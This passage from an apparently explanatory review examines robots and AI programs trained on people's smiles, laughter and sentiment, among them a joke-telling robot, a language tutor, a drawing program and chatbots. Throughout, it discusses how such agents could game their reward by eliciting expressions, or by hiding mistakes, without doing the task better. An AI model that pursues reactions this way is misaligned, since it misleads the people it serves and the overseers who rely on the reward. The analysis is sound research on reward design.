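The comparison with replay is the most informative, because replay's smiles were as frequent and as long as the infant program's and differed only in being unconnected to the student's behaviour. The difference between infant and replay remains significant after correction for three comparisons (p = .032). The comparison with mirror is much less informative, because a robot that smiles whenever the student does leaves almost no time for the student to smile alone. Infant plus has the same problem to a lesser degree.

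The dissertation also reports that students smiled more in total with the infant program than with replay (t = 3.10, p = .004). The average difference was medium-sized, about 0.55 times its standard deviation across students. This is evidence that the infant program did not gain its advantage just by avoiding smiling at the same time as the students.

The robot smiled about as much with both programs, so *b*, the effect of an agent's expression, can depend on timing as well as amount. An agent could therefore increase its reward by smiling at better moments, without smiling more.

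Replay did not respond to the student's smiles at all, so many kinds of responsive timing might have beaten it. The experiment therefore does not show that infants' timing is especially good. Students may also have smiled at times just to see what the robot would do, because the researchers had told them that it could detect smiles and that each program would respond to them differently. Ruvolo analysed only the second half of each session for this reason, although the whole sessions gave a similar pattern.

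Leslie Carver, a psychologist at the university, told the student newspaper The UCSD Guardian that even if a robot can produce the same behaviour as an infant, the infant is not necessarily doing the same thing as the robot.

### What students liked best

After each session, students rated the robot on 21 scales, such as from apathetic to responsive. The choice of measure changes which program comes out ahead:

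| Measure | Infant program compared with replay | Mirror compared with infant program |
|---|---|---|
| Student smiling while the robot was not | Infant higher (t = 2.72) | Mirror lower (t = 4.78) |
| All smiling by the student | Infant higher (t = 3.10) | No significant difference reported |
| Student's rating of the robot | Infant higher (t = 2.32) | Mirror higher (t = 2.19) |

UC San Diego's press release said the robot got students to smile as much as possible while it smiled as little as possible. The results don't support this, because the study tested only four programs and the infant program did not produce significantly more total smiling than the mirror program.

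Students also rated sessions more highly the more time they and the robot spent smiling together (r = .57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). None of the other three combinations of smiling was significantly related to the ratings, including the one the infant program was good at producing, in which only the student smiled.

Shared smiling may not have caused the higher ratings. A student who enjoys a session smiles more, which makes a mirroring robot smile more too, so the shared smiling could be a result of liking the robot. Other differences between the programs may also have affected the ratings. The mirror program never made the robot look away, whereas the infant program did so about every 20 seconds. The mirror program also flapped the robot's arms at every smile, rather than at about half of them.

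A robot rewarded for the human smiles its camera detects would normally get credit for all of them, whatever its own face was doing. It would then have no clear reason to prefer the infants' timing to mirroring. It could have a reason if designers deducted points for each of its own smiles to discourage indiscriminate smiling. The robot might then learn to smile less often but at moments when a smile had more effect, and it could still use its expressions to elicit smiles.

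### Later work on smile timing

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the robot experiment. Several later systems do time their smiles to fit the person in front of them, but none of those described here learned its timing from a reward for people's reactions. (The robots that did learn from people's smiles had other actions to choose from, such as which joke to tell.)

Bilalpur, Inan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Context-Sensitive Backchannel Smiles for Embodied AI Agents*, trained a model on videos of intimate conversations to produce the smiles that listeners give while someone else is talking, then transferred these smiles to an embodied agent. In the recordings, listeners smiled more widely when the speaker had used more words such as "no" and "never", so a listener's smile depends on more than the speaker's cheerfulness. A model trained this way copies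 the timing of people's smiles. Training doesn't reward it for finding which smiles get the most smiles in return, though it may pick up some effective timing from the people it copies.

Emo, a robot face that Columbia Engineering unveiled in 2024, learned to predict people's smiles. *Human-robot facial coexpression* reports that it can detect a smile about 839 milliseconds before it appears and smile at the same moment as the person. The person was already about to smile, so Emo can hardly have caused the smile, but it might make the smile last longer, as infants seem to do with adults' smiles. The paper argues that delayed mimicry looks insincere. The students who interacted with Diego-San don't seem to have minded a delay, though, since the mirror program waited at least half a second before responding and still got better ratings than the infant program.

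In conversation, mirroring may matter less. In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality counsellor that used a language model to talk and could copy users' smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching after two to four seconds. Twenty people tried it with and without mirroring, and with either sympathetic or neutral wording. Sympathetic wording most reliably influenced how empathic the counsellor seemed, while mirroring was only marginally related to how human it seemed.

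People who received more mirroring tended to rate the counsellor as more empathic. But the counsellor could copy a smile only after the user had smiled, so people who already liked it may have smiled more and therefore received more mirroring.

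## Two robots rewarded for smiles: a joke-teller and a language tutor

The students who sat with Diego-San could not change the programs that controlled its smiles, but two other robots, Reeti and Tega, learned from the faces of the people they interacted with. Reeti told jokes to students and adjusted its performance to their smiles and laughter. Tega played a Spanish game with preschool children and adjusted its emotional reactions to theirs. Both robots could make faces and expressive noises, so both could have learned to elicit smiles through their own expressions.

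### How the joke-teller learned

Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, wanted Reeti to learn a person's sense of humour without asking questions. They gave it 108 jokes of three kinds, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds, and it could combine a grimace with a joke or a sound. The robot learned only which category to use, such as one kind of joke or a grimace with a sound, and picked an item at random, because it might otherwise have told one successful joke over and over.

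The reward came from a webcam and a microphone in the listener's headphones. Two and a half times a second, software estimated the probability that the listener was smiling and the probability that they were laughing. The reward for each action was:

reward = ½ × average smile + ½ × average laughter

The reward was the mean of the average smile and laughter estimates, so averages of 0.6 for smiles and 0.2 for laughter gave a reward of 0.4. Both estimates were averaged from the punchline, which the researchers had marked in advance, to the end of the action. The laughter average excluded the silence before the first laugh, which gave laughs more weight.

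Reeti's grimaces and sounds have no punchline, so the reward for them was measured from the moment they began. People copied the Einstein android's smile after about a second, which would fall well within that measurement period. If one of Reeti's grimaces was a grin, a listener who copied it would have added to the reward without finding anything funny.

To choose its next action, the robot estimated the reward that each category would bring, given how amused the listener already was:

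estimated value = *w*₁ × current smile + *w*₂ × current laughter

Each category had its own two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. After an action, the robot adjusted that category's weights to bring the estimate closer to the reward it had received. It tried every category once, then chose the one with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random one 10% of the time, in case another category was better.

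Under this rule, the size of each adjustment depends on how much the listener was smiling or laughing before the action, so the robot learned most from people who were already amused and very little from making a stony-faced listener laugh. Adding a constant to the equation would have avoided this.

### Whether the learner was funnier

Twenty-four students each had two sessions of 25 actions, one with the robot learning and one with it choosing at random. Half of the students met the learning robot first. Nobody told the students how the two versions differed.

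Over both sessions, the learning robot did no better than the random one. Their average rewards differed by 0.0123 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.0157. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a *t* value of about 0.8, which is far from significant. The paper instead prints *t* = 1.714 and *p* = .022, although its text says that the type of robot made no difference. The printed *t* is exactly the threshold for a one-sided 5% test with this many people, so it may have come from a statistical table. The one-sided p-value for 0.8 is about .22, so the printed .022 may have a misplaced decimal point. *Real-Time Adaptation of a Robotic Joke Teller Based on Human Social Signals* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper on the same robot, described the learner's reward as only "slightly" higher.

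The learning robot did better when Weber and colleagues analyzed only the first sessions. The 12 students who started with it smiled and laughed more than the 12 who started with the random robot (*d* = 0.87, *p* = .02). The effect is large, but the researchers chose to drop the second sessions after seeing the results. The p-value also appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about .045.

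Students who started with the learner stayed more amused in their second session, when the robot was choosing at random. Weber and colleagues attribute this to first impressions, arguing that people who had enjoyed the robot at the start went on enjoying it. But those 12 students may just laugh easily. The two groups rated their own sense of humour about equally, but those ratings are weak evidence of how readily their faces move. Comparing each student's two sessions removes such differences, and in that comparison the learner had no clear advantage.

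Most students also seem to have laughed less in their second session, whichever robot they had. Two-thirds of the students who met the learning robot second laughed less with it than with the random robot, compared with only one-sixth of those who met it first. If people are already tiring of a robot's jokes when they meet it, the robot has less laughter to learn from.

### Grimaces or jokes

The learner came to use some categories much more than others. In 88% of its sessions it used one category at least seven times, compared with 17% of the random robot's sessions. In half of its sessions it used one category ten times or more, which the random robot never did.

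Weber and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward worked, but a learner of this kind will come to choose some categories more often than others even if all are equally funny. It keeps returning to the category with the highest estimate, which after so few attempts may be one that happened to get an early laugh. With at least seven categories, trying each one once took more than a quarter of the session.

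The paper also doesn't report which categories became favourites. A robot that settled on one kind of joke had probably found something its listener thought was funny. If it settled on grimaces, its listener might have been copying its face. The researchers must have had this information, since they counted how often the robot chose each category, but without it readers can't tell whether the robot got smiles by amusing its listener or by being copied.

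Even a clear preference for grimaces would be hard to interpret, because Reeti's task was to amuse people and a silly face can be funny in itself. The camera gives the same reward whether a person is amused by the grimace (the task route) or merely copies it (the expression route).

The questionnaires provide only limited evidence. Students sometimes found the random robot's faces funnier than the learning robot's, and Weber and colleagues suspect that they liked the variety. The learning robot may have repeated its best faces until they became less funny, or it may equally have neglected its faces in favour of jokes.

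### Laughter that makes jokes funnier

A robot comedian could also try laughing. Cell Press' *Laugh tracks make 'dad jokes' funnier* describes a 2019 experiment in which people rated corny jokes as funnier when the recording included laughter. According to Scientific American, ratings rose more with spontaneous laughter than with posed laughter, and more with intense laughter. Sophie Scott, one of the researchers, said that laughter lets people know a joke is funny and also "that it's OK to laugh", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. Her explanation is close to the social appraisal account of contagion.

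Laughter also affects people's faces. Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues (2025), in *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, played jokes to 41 people and followed each one with a three-second video of someone laughing or keeping a neutral face. Jokes followed by laughter averaged 2.41 on a five-point scale, against 2.07 for the others. In some trials the researchers asked people to keep a straight face, but electrodes over the cheek still detected the start of a smile in 14% of those trials when the person in the video laughed, compared with 8% when they didn't.

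The laughter in these experiments came from people, but artificial characters may have a similar effect. In *Laughing Together* (Mair, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2025), 20 people rated 16 jokes in a virtual-reality comedy club. Up to five virtual characters shared their table and reacted to each joke with silence, giggles or open laughter. Laughter from the rest of the club stayed the same throughout, so only the characters at the table could account for a difference.

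People tended to give higher ratings when the characters laughed more, and the headset showed that people also raised the corners of their mouths more. One laughing character seemed to work as well as five. The effect on ratings was clear in one analysis (*p* < .001) but not in another (*p* = .105), so a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

Mair and colleagues estimate that about half of the effect on ratings came from people's own smiles. The proposed explanation is that people copy the smile and then find the joke funnier because they are smiling. But the margin of error runs from 20% to more than 200%. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people smile when they find a joke funny and the experiment didn't control when they smiled.

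People who scored high on a questionnaire about going along with others rated jokes as funnier when the table laughed loudly, but those who scored low did not. A learner that adapts to one person at a time, as Reeti did, could find that laughing increases its reward with some listeners but not with others.

Reeti could have discovered this effect if some of its 23 sounds were laughs. But in all three experiments, the laughter came from someone other than the joke-teller. People may respond differently to a comedian or a robot that laughs at its own jokes.

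Checking the reward against people's opinions would not expose a comedian that relied on laughter, because hearing laughter makes people give higher ratings as well as smile more. The same check would have exposed the small-talk agent of Krämer and colleagues, whose smiles had no clear effect on its ratings. It is also debatable whether it is wrong for a comedian to make a joke funnier by laughing, since people enjoy the joke more. A tutor is a clearer case because it has a goal other than amusement.

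### A tutor that learned how to react

Tega is a furry robot about the size of a teddy bear, with a phone screen for a face. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes its use in three preschool classrooms over two months. Children aged three to five played a tablet game about a trip to Spain, with Tega as their teammate. An animated toucan on the tablet taught the Spanish words, and Tega gave hints and encouragement from a script.

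On top of the script, Tega reacted emotionally whenever the child finished a task or ran out of time. It had six kinds of reaction, each pairing a level of engagement with a positive, neutral or negative mood, and it could also choose not to react. The researchers give these examples from a scene in which the child packs a suitcase:

| Mood | Engagement | Expression | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | High | Excited | "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!" |
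| Neutral | High | Thinking | "The suitcase looks heavy." |
| Negative | High | Frustrated | "I can't decide what to pack next!" |
| Positive | Low | Laugh | "This is so much fun!" |
| Neutral | Low | None given | "I wish I could fly." |
| Negative | Low | Yawn | "I'm tired." |

Commercial software on a second phone analysed the child's face. It estimated valence, or how positive the expression was, from −100 to 100, and engagement from 0 to 100. Gordon and colleagues combined them into a reward between 0 and 100:

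reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

For a child with a neutral expression and an engagement score of 50, the reward is 20 + 30 = 50. Each extra point of engagement adds 0.6 to the reward, three times the 0.2 added by each extra point of valence. Valence and engagement are both measured from the child's face. A correct answer adds nothing to the reward, although the robot did consider whether the answer was correct when deciding how to react.

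Tega started by mirroring the child's mood, but leaned towards negative reactions when the child was wrong or not paying attention to the game. It then learned a separate policy for each child. The robot distinguished 24 situations, defined by the child's valence, engagement, recent use of the tablet and last answer. It had seven options in each situation, so it had to learn 168 values. It chose its reaction at random 75% of the time in the first session, 50% in the second and 25% from the third session on.

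This is very close to the imaginary reading tutor that smiles to make a child smile. The game taught the words in the same way whatever Tega had learned, so Tega could increase its reward only through its expressive reactions, though these could have worked indirectly. A well-timed "Woo hoo" might keep a child interested in the game, and the child might then smile at getting a word right.

### Smiles, yawns and Spanish words

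Gordon and colleagues compared children's faces in the ten seconds before and after each of the robot's movements. Engagement changed significantly only after the yawn, when it fell. Valence rose, perhaps because the children found the yawn funny. Given the weights used, a yawn would increase the reward only if it raised valence by more than three times as much as it lowered engagement.

Valence also rose after Tega nodded, leaned in with interest or made a cheerful noise, and fell sharply after the robot acted sad. These results suggest that *b* was above zero for cheerful displays. But the robot's behaviour depended on events in the game, so if it nodded mostly after correct answers, the children's pleasure at being right would look like an effect of the nod.

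Gordon and colleagues mainly compared the learning robot with one that kept its starting policy throughout. Thirty-four children took part, but the researchers excluded seven who had fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken instructions. That left nine children with each robot.

Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other (*p* = .025). The standard error was 6 in both groups, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference came from the second group, whose faces became less positive over the two months. The groups did not differ significantly in the first session or in the last.

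Tega may have learned how to cheer up each child, or the children may have got bored with a robot that always mirrored them. The learning robot tried reactions at random, so it was probably more varied and may have seemed fresher. It also moved away from a starting policy that leaned towards negative reactions, and a sad Tega lowered children's valence. A third robot that reacted at random throughout would have shown whether learning added anything. Weber and colleagues included a random robot in their experiment, and over both sessions it did about as well as their learning robot.

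Gordon and colleagues found that Tega ended up with a very different policy for each child, which they interpret as personalisation. As with Reeti's favourites, some of this difference would arise even if the children were alike, because random choices and noisy readings push policies apart. The policies were still changing after seven sessions of several minutes each. Gordon and colleagues don't report which reactions the policies came to favour, so it is unclear whether Tega became more cheerful.

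It also doesn't report whether the total reward went up. Tega's movements had hardly changed engagement, which made up 60% of the reward's weight, so the researchers did not expect learning to affect it.

Children did learn some Spanish words, especially those that came up often, such as the words for "blue" and "monkey". But Gordon and colleagues tested this for the system as a whole and did not compare the two robots, so Tega's learning may have helped the children's vocabulary, harmed it or made no difference. The tutor could have raised its score by being good company while teaching no better, but the experiment does not establish this.

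### The same robot choosing stories

Tega had a different set of choices in a 2019 study by Park, Grover and colleagues, *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*. It told stories to children aged four to six who were learning English or growing up with two languages. The robot learned how hard the words and grammar should be for each child, and picked from 81 picture books accordingly. It could not learn to be more expressive, because the researchers kept its expressiveness the same for every child.

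The reward also differed because half of it depended on learning. After each story, the child retold it, and the robot received up to 100 points if the child reused phrases with new words and more difficult grammar, and lost 100 if the child reused no phrases.

The other half measured engagement, partly from the child's face. Software rated how expressive the face was, and the robot sorted the rating into four levels based on that child's usual range. If *n* is the level from 1 to 4, the engagement score was 25*n* when the child answered the robot's question and 25(*n* − 5) when the child did not, so even a child at the most expressive level scored −25 without answering. Answering added 125 points at any level, while going from the least to the most expressive level added only 75.

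Sixty-seven children took part, in three groups. One group heard stories the robot chose for them, another heard a fixed series of stories, and the third only took the tests. Before and after the storytelling, Park and colleagues tested the children on 25 uncommon words, such as "clamor", by asking them to pick the right picture out of four. Random guessing would get 75% of the answers wrong on average.

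| Group | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories chosen for the child | 74% | 51% |
| Fixed series of stories | 75% | 61% |
| No robot | 79% | 75% |

The difference between the two groups with a robot was significant (*p* = .028, *d* = 0.69). The robot was equally expressive with both groups, so this is good evidence for a gain through the task route. It doesn't show whether including the children's facial expressions in the reward helped, because a robot rewarded only for what the children learned might have done just as well.

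The faces may not have helped much. Children's faces were more expressive when they went on to attempt an answer than when they didn't, but the difference was tiny across all the children (*r* = .095) and modest among those with the learning robot (*r* = .24). The children with the learning robot also leaned forward more during the stories and had higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal. But their skin conductance was already higher during the greeting, even though both groups got the same greeting. They may have been looking forward to the story or been more excitable to begin with.

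The two Tega experiments differ in both the robot's choices and its reward, so they can't show which change mattered more. But each change limits how much reward the robot can gain through its own expressions. A robot with a fixed level of expressiveness cannot learn to smile more, and neither can an agent with no expressive actions, such as a drawing program. And if the reward depends mostly on answers and retold stories, the robot gets little reward for a child's smile alone.

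### Social robots that learn from reactions

Other robots besides Reeti and Tega have learned from people's responses. Weber and colleagues describe one that learned how to support chess players from their smiles, their gaze and the state of the game, and others that learned how close to stand, how much to look at people and how fast to move. Many of these robots combined people's reactions with deliberate feedback or information about the task. Reeti was unusual in learning only from smiles and laughter.

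A robot can exploit only the responses it can sense. Jon, a robot comedian at Oregon State University, measured a joke's success only by sound, so a listener's silent smile would not have affected its score. *Read the Room, Robot!*, by Gray, Myers and Fitter, describes a preliminary comedy robot that also tracks people's facial movements. If such a robot learned from what it saw, silent smiles would affect its score too.

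Robots from 2025 and 2026 that learn from people's faces in this way are hard to find. *HAPI* (2025) comes close, but its model learns a robot's facial expressions from which expressions people prefer rather than from how their own faces respond. The two can differ, since someone can prefer a warm smile without returning it.

The approach is still in use. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026) names two usual ways for a robot to adapt to its user. The robot can learn by reinforcement from the user's immediate reactions, or a language model can write its responses using information about the user and their past conversations. According to the paper, neither captures people's preferences, including long-term ones, well enough. Tega's 2016 reward had this weakness because it depended on a child's facial expression but not on the words the child would remember.

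A language model would also give a learning robot far more ways to be warm than Tega's six kinds of reaction. The robot could vary every sentence to suit the person, but it would have many more possibilities to test, and Tega's policies had not settled after seven sessions with only 168 values to learn.

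## A drawing program trained on viewers' faces

In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) trained a drawing program on the facial expressions of people looking at its sketches, and the cats it drew came to have larger, smiling faces. Unlike Reeti and Tega, the program has no face of its own, but it may still have an expression route through the faces it draws.

### From webcam to sketch

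Jaques and colleagues started with Sketch RNN, a neural network that had learned to draw animals, vehicles and other objects from sketches people made in the online game Quick, Draw! It produces each sketch, stroke by stroke, from a list of 128 numbers. Changing the numbers changes the drawing, and a random list usually gives something recognisable. The training had four steps:

1. Sketch RNN drew 334 sketches from random lists, and a web page showed them to 28 people.
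2. Each viewer's webcam recorded their face while they looked. Software scored expressions such as amusement, contentment, concentration and sadness, relative to that person's average, since some people look gloomier than others at rest.
3. A second network learned to predict these scores from the 128 numbers behind each sketch.
4. A third network learned to alter new random lists so that the second network would predict better scores. Sketch RNN then drew from the altered lists.

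To decide which expressions counted as better, the researchers ran a pilot study in which seven people viewed and rated 30 sketches. Ratings were higher when viewers showed more contentment (r = .58) or amusement (r = .55), and lower when they showed more concentration, which looks like frowning (r = −.58), or sadness (r = −.41). Training therefore favoured contentment and amusement and penalised concentration and sadness.

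Unlike Reeti, the drawing program had only one round of feedback, and its third network relied entirely on the second network's predictions. If those predictions were wrong, the new sketches could have scored well with the second network without appealing to real people, so the researchers needed to test them on new viewers.

### What new viewers thought

In the first test, 76 people saw 536 sketches, some from the original program and some from the trained one. Neither the viewers nor the researchers knew which was which. The trained program's sketches evoked more amusement (t = 2.31) and less sadness (t = −2.01). Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended direction, but not significantly.

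These effects are small. Assuming each program supplied half of the sketches, the difference in amusement is about *d* = 0.2. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four expressions.

The second test gives much stronger evidence. Seventy-nine people compared pairs of sketches and said which they preferred. They chose the trained program's sketch 2,843 times (62%) and the original program's 1,770 times (38%). The program had improved on a measure that its training did not use, so it had learned more than how to trigger facial reflexes.

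### The cat and the rhinoceros

Jaques and colleagues write that the program seems to have learned that people smile more and frown less at cats with larger, smiling faces and whiskers, but they don't discuss why.

The drawings may have been better cats. A big face with whiskers is easy to recognise, and viewers may have smiled because they liked the drawing, which would be the task route. Or they may have been responding to the smile itself, much as people in the experiment by Tsai and colleagues reported more happiness after seeing a still picture of a smiling character. That would be the expression route, with the smile in the drawing instead of on a robot's face.

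The data don't show which explanation is right. The training set had only 63 to 69 sketches of each kind of object, and the second network would predict higher scores for smiling cats in either case. If the smiling cats also had bigger faces and clearer whiskers, the network could not separate the effect of the smile from the effects of those features. The preference test doesn't help, because someone might choose a smiling cat for being well drawn or for looking friendly, and the published totals combine all the objects. Showing people the same cat with its mouth curved up, straight or curved down would isolate the effect of the smile.

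The original program often drew rhinoceroses that looked like something else or like a scribble. After training, it consistently drew more realistic ones. Jaques and colleagues don't mention smiles on the rhinoceroses, and the obvious explanation for the improvement is that people react better to drawings they can recognise. Facial feedback therefore carried useful information about quality, even with fewer than 70 examples.

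Drawing friendlier cats may suit a program meant to please people with its sketches. But if the cats' smiles earned the reward, this kind of training would push the program to draw a smile even when someone asks for an angry cat.

### Smiles at scribbles

Viewers also smiled for reasons unrelated to the sketch. Jaques and colleagues noticed people smiling at the idea of a machine that draws or at their own faces in the webcam window, and one viewer smiled broadly at a scribble.

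People also looked sadder (r = .25) and seemed to concentrate less (r = −.16) the more sketches they had seen. The same drawing could therefore get a different score depending on when it appeared. *REACT* (2024), which provides two datasets of people's reactions to robots, likewise reports preliminary evidence that interpreting a reaction requires knowing what happened earlier in the interaction.

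A larger study found a much weaker link between smiling and liking than the pilot had. Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023), in *FERGI*, recorded the faces of 33 people as they looked at 2,827 images that Stable Diffusion had generated from their own descriptions. The correlation between smiling and image ratings was about 0.08. Lowered brows had a stronger correlation with ratings, at −0.18. The pilot's correlations came from just 30 sketches, so they may have been high partly by chance.

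Smiling was more closely related to how extreme the rating was (0.14), which suggests that people smiled at some terrible images as well as some excellent ones. They also smiled more at images they found amusing, but not significantly more at images they found satisfying. A program rewarded only for smiles could therefore increase its reward by making comically bad pictures.

Using the whole face works better than using the smile alone. A network that Feng and colleagues trained on 12 facial movements picked the image a person preferred in 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding its score to those of three existing models that judge images raised their combined accuracy from 65.8% to 68.6%. Feng and colleagues did not train an image generator with these scores.

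### Whether a wish to please would make AI safer

Jaques and colleagues saw their program as a step towards safer AI. They argue that an agent motivated by the satisfaction people express would be "less likely to take actions against human interest". Their example is a home assistant that notices when a user sounds angry or frustrated and learns not to repeat what upset them.

There is a good case for this, because designers can't list every way an assistant might annoy or harm someone, but people often react to harms that nobody foresaw. If the assistant starts the vacuum cleaner at three in the morning, its owner will groan whether or not the designers had thought of that. The owner reacts at once and needs no technical knowledge to do so. The drawing program has the same advantage on a small scale, since nobody had to write down what makes a good drawing of a rhinoceros.

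The approach has the same weakness as Hibbard's 2001 plan, which also rewarded machines for expressions of happiness. Jaques and colleagues want the agent to choose actions that "appear to please humans as measured through these signals". That protects people only from harms that they notice and visibly react to. If an assistant gives bad advice in a pleasant voice, its users may never react angrily. The experiment could not test the safety argument, because a program that draws cats and crabs has little opportunity to harm anyone. Some of the same researchers later trained chatbots on users' reactions, which a chatbot can improve by being charming as well as by being useful.

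### Learning what a face means

Jaques and colleagues decided which expressions to reward before they trained their program. In EMPATHIC, the experiment in which people's pay depended on a cartoon bus, Cui and colleagues instead had a network learn what people's reactions meant from events whose value the researchers already knew. The network took in the movements of a viewer's face and head and estimated the probabilities that the bus had just gained 6 points, lost 1 or lost 5.

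Nods tended to follow good events and frowns bad ones. Smiles were common but not strongly related to either kind of event. Cui and colleagues point out that this contradicts several earlier studies, which had treated every smile as positive feedback.

The bus then used the network to work out what its viewer wanted. Passengers, roadblocks and parked cars can be matched with the three values in six ways, and the bus began by treating all six as equally likely. After each event, it updated them:

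new probability of a match ∝ old probability × probability of the event's value, given the reaction

Suppose the bus picks up a passenger and the viewer nods. The network might give a 60% probability to a gain of 6 points, 25% to a loss of 1 and 15% to a loss of 5. Matches in which passengers gain 6 points then become four times as likely as before, relative to matches in which they lose 5 points. The bus drives in whatever way would earn the most points under the most likely match.

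On recordings held back from training, the network ranked the three objects significantly better than chance (p = .0024). The researchers then tested the system live with ten new people. In nine of the ten sessions the bus earned more than it would have by driving at random, and in seven its final belief led to the best driving. The Covid-19 pandemic prevented normal testing, so these were informal trials, run at home with unpaid friends.

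The network also worked on a second task. Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. The network had never learned from reactions to this robot, but its average scores ranked eight arm movements in roughly the right order (rank correlation of 0.70, p = .034).

### How much a missing face prevents

The bus and the arm could not smile at people to make them smile back, but movement can also provoke reactions. Cui and colleagues made the bus occasionally change its plans at random because they thought surprised people would react more. A bus rewarded directly for lively reactions might learn to swerve to provoke them.

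EMPATHIC's bus had no such incentive, because it used reactions as evidence about the objects on the map. The six possibilities it considered covered the values of passengers, roadblocks and cars, but not the value of a smile. Misleading reactions could therefore send the bus to the wrong objects, but could not teach it to seek reactions. This protection is probably stronger than the lack of a face, but it requires designers to list the possible goals in advance, which is easy for three objects on a map and much harder for a conversation.

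Using the network's output as the reward for a robot with a face would also remove the protection, because the network doesn't account for what the robot has just done. Cui and colleagues warn that people might fake reactions to manipulate a robot, but their list of risks doesn't include a robot learning to elicit reactions.

Even a face that never moves may affect feedback. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) had 14 people watch recordings of a robot arm and press keys to mark good and bad behaviour. A screen on the robot showed either a cute face, with large eyes set low, or a plainer one. People gave the cute robot 2.65 positive presses for each negative one, compared with 1.71 for the plain robot. The difference may be due to chance (p = .061), and the study measured deliberate key presses rather than implicit reactions.

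A robot with a fixed face can't learn to be cuter, but too much praise can still spoil its learning. Eggers and colleagues describe an effect from earlier research in which an agent that is praised for almost everything goes round in circles, because finishing the task would end the praise.

### From faces to actions

In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, says EMPATHIC inspired her to study learning from implicit feedback alone. She recorded people playing a version of the video game Space Invaders with an artificial partner. Their faces, gaze and head movements predicted fairly well how they wanted the partner to behave. But one player who looked confused and upset, apparently at her partner, had just lost her first life in the game. Candon concluded that implicit feedback was too hard to use by itself and began combining it with deliberate feedback.

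*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that helps people make pizza. Qiping Zhang was also one of EMPATHIC's two lead authors. The robot learns from buttons for good and bad behaviour and from what the person does with the ingredients, on the assumption that people's actions reveal how they want the work done. In simulations, using both sources gave better estimates of people's preferences, and tests with real people showed a similar trend.

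This robot doesn't use facial expressions, so it would gain nothing from a returned smile. It could benefit from smiling only if that changed how people cooked or which buttons they pressed. This protection may be temporary, since Candon told AIhub she planned to add facial reactions.

Other recent work reads faces only to detect mistakes. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) used cameras worn around the neck to record people watching videos, some of which showed robots or humans failing at something. With usable data from 25 people, its model recognised reactions to failure better than standard methods using an ordinary camera. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports that models can also recognise repeated errors, though the researchers did not test them on people entirely new to the models. Neither project trained a robot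 on these reactions. A robot penalised when people looked dismayed could reduce the penalty by hiding its mistakes as well as by making fewer.

Replacing faces with other signals can give agents new, unintended ways to earn reward. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 people as they read answers from language models. The researchers predicted which of two answers a person preferred with 55% accuracy from the text alone, and with 64% accuracy when they added the movements. When they used these new predictions to train eight language models, the answers improved nearly three times as much as with the text-only predictions.

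Long answers make people move the mouse more because they have to scroll, while a cheerful tone has no such effect. Chang and colleagues think scrolling accounts for some of the mouse's usefulness as a signal, so a model trained on mouse movements might learn to write longer answers. They also expect future assistants to use people's facial expressions, which would again let a model earn rewards through warmth.

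## Chatbots trained on users' cheerfulness and laughter

The most direct evidence that machines can learn to be cheerful for a reward comes from two chatbot studies, published in 2019 and 2020 by some of the researchers behind the drawing program. The bots and users communicated only in text, and software scored the users' replies for signs of enjoyment.

### Scoring the user's reply

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, built more than 40 chatbots from film dialogue and Reddit conversations and let people talk to them online for several months. This produced 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot responses. The researchers then scored the stored conversations on seven measures:

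| What earned a reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's reply | 14% |
| A shift from negative to positive sentiment | 14% |
| Laughter in the user's reply | 15% |
| Number of words in the user's reply | 15% |
| Number of turns in the conversation | 12% |
| Similarity in meaning between the user's message and the bot's response | 14% |
| A question in the bot's response | 16% |

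About 70% of the reward's weight depended on how users responded. The rest depended on whether the bots stayed on topic and asked questions. The reward did not directly favour a cheerful tone from the bots.

To measure sentiment, the researchers used DeepMoji, software that had learned from Twitter posts to predict which of 64 emojis suits a text. They gave each emoji a positive or negative weight. They measured laughter more crudely, by counting how often the string "ha" occurred. They describe laughter as extremely rare, so the software probably ignored the "ha" in ordinary words such as "thanks", "that" and "happy".

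The new bots learned only from these stored conversations. At each point in a sentence, a network estimated how much reward would follow from each of 20,000 possible next words. Most sequences of words never occur in 14,232 exchanges, so many of these estimates were guesses, and some were much too high. A bot that always picks the word with the highest estimate will tend to pick words whose reward is badly overestimated. If it talked to people as it learned, it would soon find that those words earned less reward than estimated, but stored data can't correct the error.

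### What the KL penalty does

The researchers' main remedy was a KL penalty, a training cost for drifting away from the behaviour of the original model. Each bot started as a copy of a model that had learned ordinary conversation, and training then maximised:

reward / 2 − drift

The drift is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the words the bot produces. Suppose the original model would follow "I'm so" with "happy" 5% of the time, and the trained bot does so 20% of the time. The word is now four times as likely, so each use of it counts as log 4, or about 1.4, in the average.

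For a single choice of word, the best policy under this penalty is:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / 2)

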